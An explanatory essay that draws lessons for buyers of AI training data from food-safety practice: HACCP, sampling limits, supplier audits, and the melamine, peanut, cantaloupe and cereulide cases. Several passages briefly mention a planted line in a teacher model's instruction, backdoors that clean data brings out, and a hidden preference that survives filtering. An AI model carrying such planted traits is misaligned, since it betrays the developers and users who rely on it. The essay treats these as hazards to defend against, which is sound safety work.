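Food buyers faced this problem long before data buyers did. A can of infant formula contains ingredients from many companies, and a can must be opened to be tested, so testing enough cans to be sure of the rest would leave few to sell. Manufacturers therefore rely mainly on controlling how they make the food, and test the finished product to check that the controls worked.

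### Controlling the process

In the 1960s, Pillsbury was making food for NASA's astronauts and found that it would have to destroy much of each batch in testing to be reasonably sure that the rest was safe. So it worked with NASA and the US Army to develop hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP). Under HACCP, a manufacturer lists the possible hazards, finds the steps where it can prevent or remove each one, and monitors those steps. US rules now require HACCP for seafood, juice, meat and poultry, and something similar for most other food.

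The table applies the seven parts of HACCP to pasteurised milk and to one hazard in the machine-drafted half of the hypothetical legal-answers purchase.

| Part | Pasteurised milk | Machine-drafted answers |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the hazard | Harmful bacteria in raw milk | A line planted in the instruction to the teacher model |
| Choose the control point | Heating | Sending the request |
| Set a limit | 72°C for at least 15 seconds | Instruction has the same hash as the approved text |
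| Monitor | Continuous temperature record | Software checks every request |
| Correct failures | A valve sends underheated milk back | Software blocks the request |
| Verify | Check the thermometer against a reference | Compare the log with the provider's bill |
| Keep records | Temperature charts | Signed request log |

Heating is a more powerful control than the hash check because it kills Salmonella whether or not anyone knows it is there, while the hash check stops only a hazard that someone thought of. No step in producing a dataset, not even rewriting every answer, reliably removes unknown traits.

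FSIS's *Response to Questions Posed By the Department of Defense Regarding Microbiological Criteria* (2020), which advises a large government food buyer, includes diagrams of food production that mark each important step with a letter. C marks a step where contamination may occur, G a step where bacteria can grow, K a step that kills them, and S a point where the supplier should sample. A data buyer could ask a vendor for the same kind of diagram. In a diagram for the legal answers, C would mark writing, drafting, review and storage. G would mark the mixing of lots, since clean data can bring out a backdoor, and no step would be marked K.

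In a letter to the infant formula industry, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2026) repeated its view that suppliers of ingredients that go into a product without a kill step (a treatment that destroys pathogens) are an extension of the manufacturer's own process. By that reasoning, a developer should hold a data vendor to the standards it sets for its own staff.

### What a food sample can miss

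The International Commission on Microbiological Specifications for Foods (ICMSF) designed sampling plans for food in international trade, where a buyer may know little about how the producer made a shipment. Dahms (2018) explains that the plans take account of how people are expected to handle and eat the food. For dangerous bacteria, the plans allow no positive samples, and the number of samples rises from 5 to 60 with the severity of the illness and the chance that handling will increase the hazard.

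Zwietering (2020), in *Microbiological Testing and Performance of Sampling Plans*, calculated how a plan with 30 samples and no positives allowed would perform. If 5% of the packs are contaminated, the lot passes 21% of the time. If 1% are contaminated, which is 1,000 packs in a lot of 100,000, it passes 74% of the time. Zwietering, a member of the ICMSF, concludes that testing the end product supports safety only to a very limited extent. He also lists the idea that bacteria spread evenly through a batch as a misconception.

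The odds can be worse for spores, the dormant form in which some bacteria survive heat and drying. Scientific American's *Botulism outbreaks linked to infant formula underscore the limits of testing* reports that experts have estimated that contaminated formula may contain as little as one spore of the botulism bacterium per three kilograms. US rules require manufacturers to test 60 samples of 25 grams from each lot of powdered formula for Salmonella. At that level of contamination, those 1.5 kilograms would contain half a botulism spore on average. If the spores were scattered at random, the chance that the samples contained none would be $e^{-0.5}$, or 61%, and even a perfect laboratory test would then miss the contamination.

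### What US law requires of the buyer

A US food manufacturer that relies on a supplier to control a hazard must approve the supplier, check it before using the ingredient, and repeat the check periodically. The check may be an audit, a laboratory test or a review of the supplier's safety records. If exposure to the hazard would probably cause serious harm or death, eCFR's *Conducting supplier verification activities for raw materials and other ingredients*, the current federal rule, requires an on-site audit every year unless the manufacturer can justify in writing that other checks or less frequent audits give adequate assurance.

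eCFR's *Onsite audit* requires a qualified auditor to perform the audit. The supplier may hire the auditor and pass on the report, but the fee can't depend on the result, and the auditor can't have a financial conflict that influences it. Importers have similar duties under the Foreign Supplier Verification Program, where a yearly audit is also the usual check for the most serious hazards.

For less serious hazards, buyers often rely on a certificate of analysis, a document that reports test results for a particular lot. If a manufacturer uses testing to verify a supplier, it must record the lot, the number of samples, the method, the dates, the results and the laboratory. A good certificate shows only that some samples passed some tests. It doesn't cover hazards that weren't tested for, and if the supplier chose the samples, the buyer can't be sure they represent the lot. A data vendor's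 quality report should give equivalent details, including the lot's hash and the row numbers of the sample. The buyer should also be able to confirm the results directly with whoever did the testing.

Shipping adulterated food across state lines is a federal crime even if the shipper did not know it was adulterated, and a first offence can bring up to a year in prison. Section 303(c)(2) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act protects a company from this penalty if it received the food in good faith and holds a signed guaranty from its US supplier that the food was not adulterated or misbranded. Giving a false guaranty is also an offence, unless the supplier relied in good faith on a guaranty from its own source. The guaranty doesn't prevent FDA from seizing the food or injured customers from suing, and it doesn't protect a company that intended to deceive.

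This goes further than a data vendor's warranty on copyright, which doesn't excuse the buyer's own infringement.

The law is less advanced on tracing. FDA's traceability rule covers a list of higher-risk foods that includes nut butters and melons but not infant formula. Companies must keep electronic records, including lot codes, of events such as packing, shipping and receiving, and supply them within 24 hours, according to NC State Extension's *FDA FSMA 204 Food Traceability Rule*. The original compliance date was January 20, 2026. FDA proposed moving it to July 20, 2028, in *Requirements for Additional Traceability Records for Certain Foods* (2025). Congress then barred the agency from spending that year's funds on enforcement before the proposed date, according to Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration’s Food Traceability Rule*.

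The FDA explained that even well-prepared companies depend on accurate data from trading partners who may not be ready. A data vendor has the same problem when its subcontractors keep poor records.

### Melamine and the protein test

In 2008 Chinese infant formula containing melamine, an industrial chemical used to make plastics, made nearly 300,000 children ill and killed at least six. Dairies judged milk partly by its protein content, and people who collected milk from farms had been watering it down. Laboratories usually estimated protein by measuring nitrogen and multiplying the result by 6.38, because nitrogen makes up about 16% of milk protein.

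Melamine is two-thirds nitrogen, so one gram of it registers as about 4.25 grams of protein. Someone who added 200 millilitres of water to a litre of milk containing 30 grams of protein could restore the original reading with about 1.4 grams of melamine. The test worked as designed, but the cheats had chosen a substance that the laboratory would count as protein.

Two other safeguards failed. Food companies had some warning, because melamine had turned up in pet food in the United States in 2007 after Chinese suppliers added it to wheat gluten. Sanlu, the dairy company at the centre of the scandal, was exempt from government quality inspections under a Chinese policy for companies with good records. China abolished these exemptions in September 2008.

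A data vendor can also tailor its data to pass a known test. If the contract names an AI-text detector and a threshold, a subcontractor can reword each machine draft until it passes. Naming the detector is still sensible, because the vendor needs to know on what grounds the buyer may reject a lot. The buyer can run other, undisclosed checks and use a bad result to trigger an audit rather than a rejection. It should also prefer evidence that is hard to fake. Rewording an answer takes seconds, but faking the work log, early hashes and payment records of several hundred lawyers would take much more work.

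### Two high audit scores

Peanut Corporation of America sold peanut butter and peanut paste to other food companies. In 2008 and 2009, Salmonella in its products made 714 people ill in 46 states, and the outbreak may have contributed to nine deaths. Earlier in 2008, a private auditor had rated its plant in Blakely, Georgia, "superior". Peanut Corporation had paid for the audit. The auditor was an expert in fresh produce and reportedly didn't know that peanuts could easily carry Salmonella.

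Customers also had certificates of analysis. Prosecutors showed that the company had shipped peanut products with certificates reporting no Salmonella when tests had found it or had never been done. Its former president, Stewart Parnell, was sentenced to 28 years in prison in 2015. Customers had to recall more than 3,900 of their products. They couldn't expect much compensation from the company, which had filed for bankruptcy within weeks of its own recall.

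Nestlé avoided the problem because it had sent its own auditors to Peanut Corporation's plants in 2002 and 2006 and decided not to buy.

Jensen Farms, a melon grower in Colorado, scored 96 out of 100 in a private audit in July 2011. Within days, people began to fall ill with Listeria from its cantaloupes, and the outbreak killed 33. The farm had recently begun washing melons on second-hand equipment built for potatoes and had stopped adding disinfectant to the water. The auditor noted the lack of disinfectant on the first page of the report, but the scoring system took off no points for it, so a buyer who looked only at the score would have missed the report's most important finding.

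Jensen Farms paid for its audit too. These two cases can't prove that payment caused the high scores, since ignorance of peanuts and a poor scoring system would explain much of them. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan published better evidence in 2013, from an experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, India. When factories chose and paid their own auditors, the auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the true figure was 59%. For another group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These changes reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%.

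A data buyer can copy most of this. It can pick the auditor at random from a short list, pay a flat fee, and have a second person repeat a tenth of the checks. It should ask whether the auditor has ever examined a dataset, since someone who has audited only server rooms may be as unprepared for the job as the produce expert was for a peanut plant. The auditor should report serious faults separately from any overall score. According to eCFR, audit reports under the US scheme for accredited auditors of foreign food plants must list serious deficiencies and the plan for correcting each one. The auditor must also tell FDA immediately about a serious risk to public health, whereas SOC 2 has no such requirement to notify a regulator.

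### Contaminated infant formula

In late November 2025, a Swiss company found cereulide, a toxin produced by some strains of the bacterium *Bacillus cereus* that causes vomiting, in infant formula at its factory in the Netherlands. ECDC and EFSA's *Multi-country foodborne event caused by cereulide in infant formula products* (2026), an assessment by two European Union agencies, traces the toxin to arachidonic acid (ARA) oil, an ingredient the company had bought. A Chinese producer had made the oil, and another Swiss firm had blended it with other oils. The recall began on December 10. By February, eight companies that had received the oil had recalled products. Most of them had bought it through different suppliers, so using separate suppliers gave them little protection.

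The assessment does not name the companies, but Iraola Iribarren (2026) lists Nestlé, Danone and Lactalis among those that recalled formula. FDA identifies the oil's producer as CABIO Biotech of Wuhan. Since May 12, 2026, FDA has allowed US ports to detain the company's ARA oil without examining it. The agency counts nearly 150 suspected and confirmed cases in ten countries, though doctors find them hard to confirm because ordinary stomach viruses cause the same symptoms.

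Contaminated oil had been arriving since October 2024, more than a year before anyone noticed. The industry had considered ARA oil low-risk, according to DairyReporter's *Danone and Lactalis embroiled in global infant formula crisis* (2026). Germany's risk assessment institute, BfR, knew of no earlier scientific report of cereulide in infant formula (*Product recalls following the detection of cereulide in infant formula*, 2026). EU law did set a hygiene limit for the bacterium that produces the toxin. But even boiling doesn't destroy the toxin, so a heated product can have a very low count of live bacteria and still contain it. Similarly, in Phantom Transfer, filtering out the visible references to a preference didn't remove the preference.

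The Swiss blender could date the contamination because it was able to analyse every delivery since April 2023. A developer that keeps an exact copy of each lot can likewise apply a test that didn't exist when it bought the data.

A separate contamination in the United States involved the bacterium that causes botulism, a paralyzing illness. Formula from ByHeart made 48 infants ill in 17 states in 2025, and formula from Nara Organics made four ill in 2026, according to FDA's *Post-Outbreak Response Activities*. Both brands used milk from the same supplier, Organic West Milk, dried by the same company. Genetic tests matched bacteria from a baby who had drunk Nara's formula with bacteria from unopened cans of ByHeart's. FDA has concluded that the outbreaks share a source but hasn't established where the milk became contaminated. After a sample of Organic West's powder tested positive, an owner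 of the company said nothing had been proven about its milk (PBS's *Two companies supplied dried milk powder linked to botulism*).

US rules didn't require botulism tests on formula, and as of August 20, 2026, the required tests still covered only two other organisms, according to *The FDA has now written the infant formula industry three letters* (2026), a Marler Blog post by a lawyer who represents food-poisoning victims. Nara had screened every batch anyway, using an indicator test that the ICMSF recommended. The test counts a wider group of related bacteria, on the theory that high numbers are a warning sign.

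In *Detection and characterization of Clostridium botulinum isolated from powdered infant formula*, Nadala, Themeli and colleagues (2026) applied the indicator test to 106 samples of ByHeart's finished formula and base powder. Three samples tested positive, but none of them contained the botulism toxin genes that the researchers looked for. All eight samples in which they confirmed the botulism bacterium tested negative. Two of the researchers work for ByHeart, which has an interest in showing that the standard test would not have prevented its outbreak, but Nara's experience supports the same conclusion.

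A buyer of training data also relies on indicators, such as legal accuracy and agreement between reviewers. It should at least write down which hazards each test covers, because any hazard that no test covers will go undetected.

The outbreaks also show how a recall can go wrong. During the ByHeart investigation, FDA asked Organic West which other formula makers it supplied. The list FDA received was incomplete and didn't lead it to Nara. The supplier acknowledged this after babies had fallen ill from Nara's formula (FDA's *Outbreak Investigation of Infant Botulism* (2026)). A data vendor that sells through brokers may not know every final customer. The buyer should require each reseller to keep its own customer list and pass warnings on, and should test this once with a harmless message.

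### Where the comparison breaks down

Scientists can usually build a test for a food hazard once they know about it. When the cereulide recalls began, there was no agreed safe limit, according to FoodNavigator's *From regulatory gaps to litigation* (2026). The EU's food safety agency published thresholds within eight weeks, and German laboratories refined their method to measure smaller amounts. Nadala and colleagues had to test more than 1,500 bacterial colonies to isolate botulism spores once, but the spores' DNA could still link a sick child to a can. If a fine-tuned model flatters its users, no comparable marker links the flattery to a particular lot of training data, and nobody has set a safe limit for it.

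Data has some advantages over food. Testing a row doesn't use it up, so software can check every row of a 50,000-row dataset, and a stored copy doesn't spoil. A developer can also try the data on a disposable model first, whereas infant formula makers can't test their ingredients on babies.

The biggest difference is that food companies have a legal duty to verify their suppliers, which they can't waive by contract. The FDA can also inspect plants, block imports and order recalls regardless of the contract terms. Data buyers have some duties they can't waive either, such as those on personal data and public disclosure, but neither the United States nor Europe imposes a general duty to check that a purchased dataset is safe to train on.

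Datasets also appear to have no public recall system like the FDA's published recalls or the EU's alert network for food. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford reported that LAION-5B, a public dataset of links to about five billion images, included links to child sexual abuse material. LAION, the non-profit that compiled it, took it offline and released a cleaned version in August 2024. It could withdraw its own files, but not the copies other people had downloaded or the models they had already trained on them.
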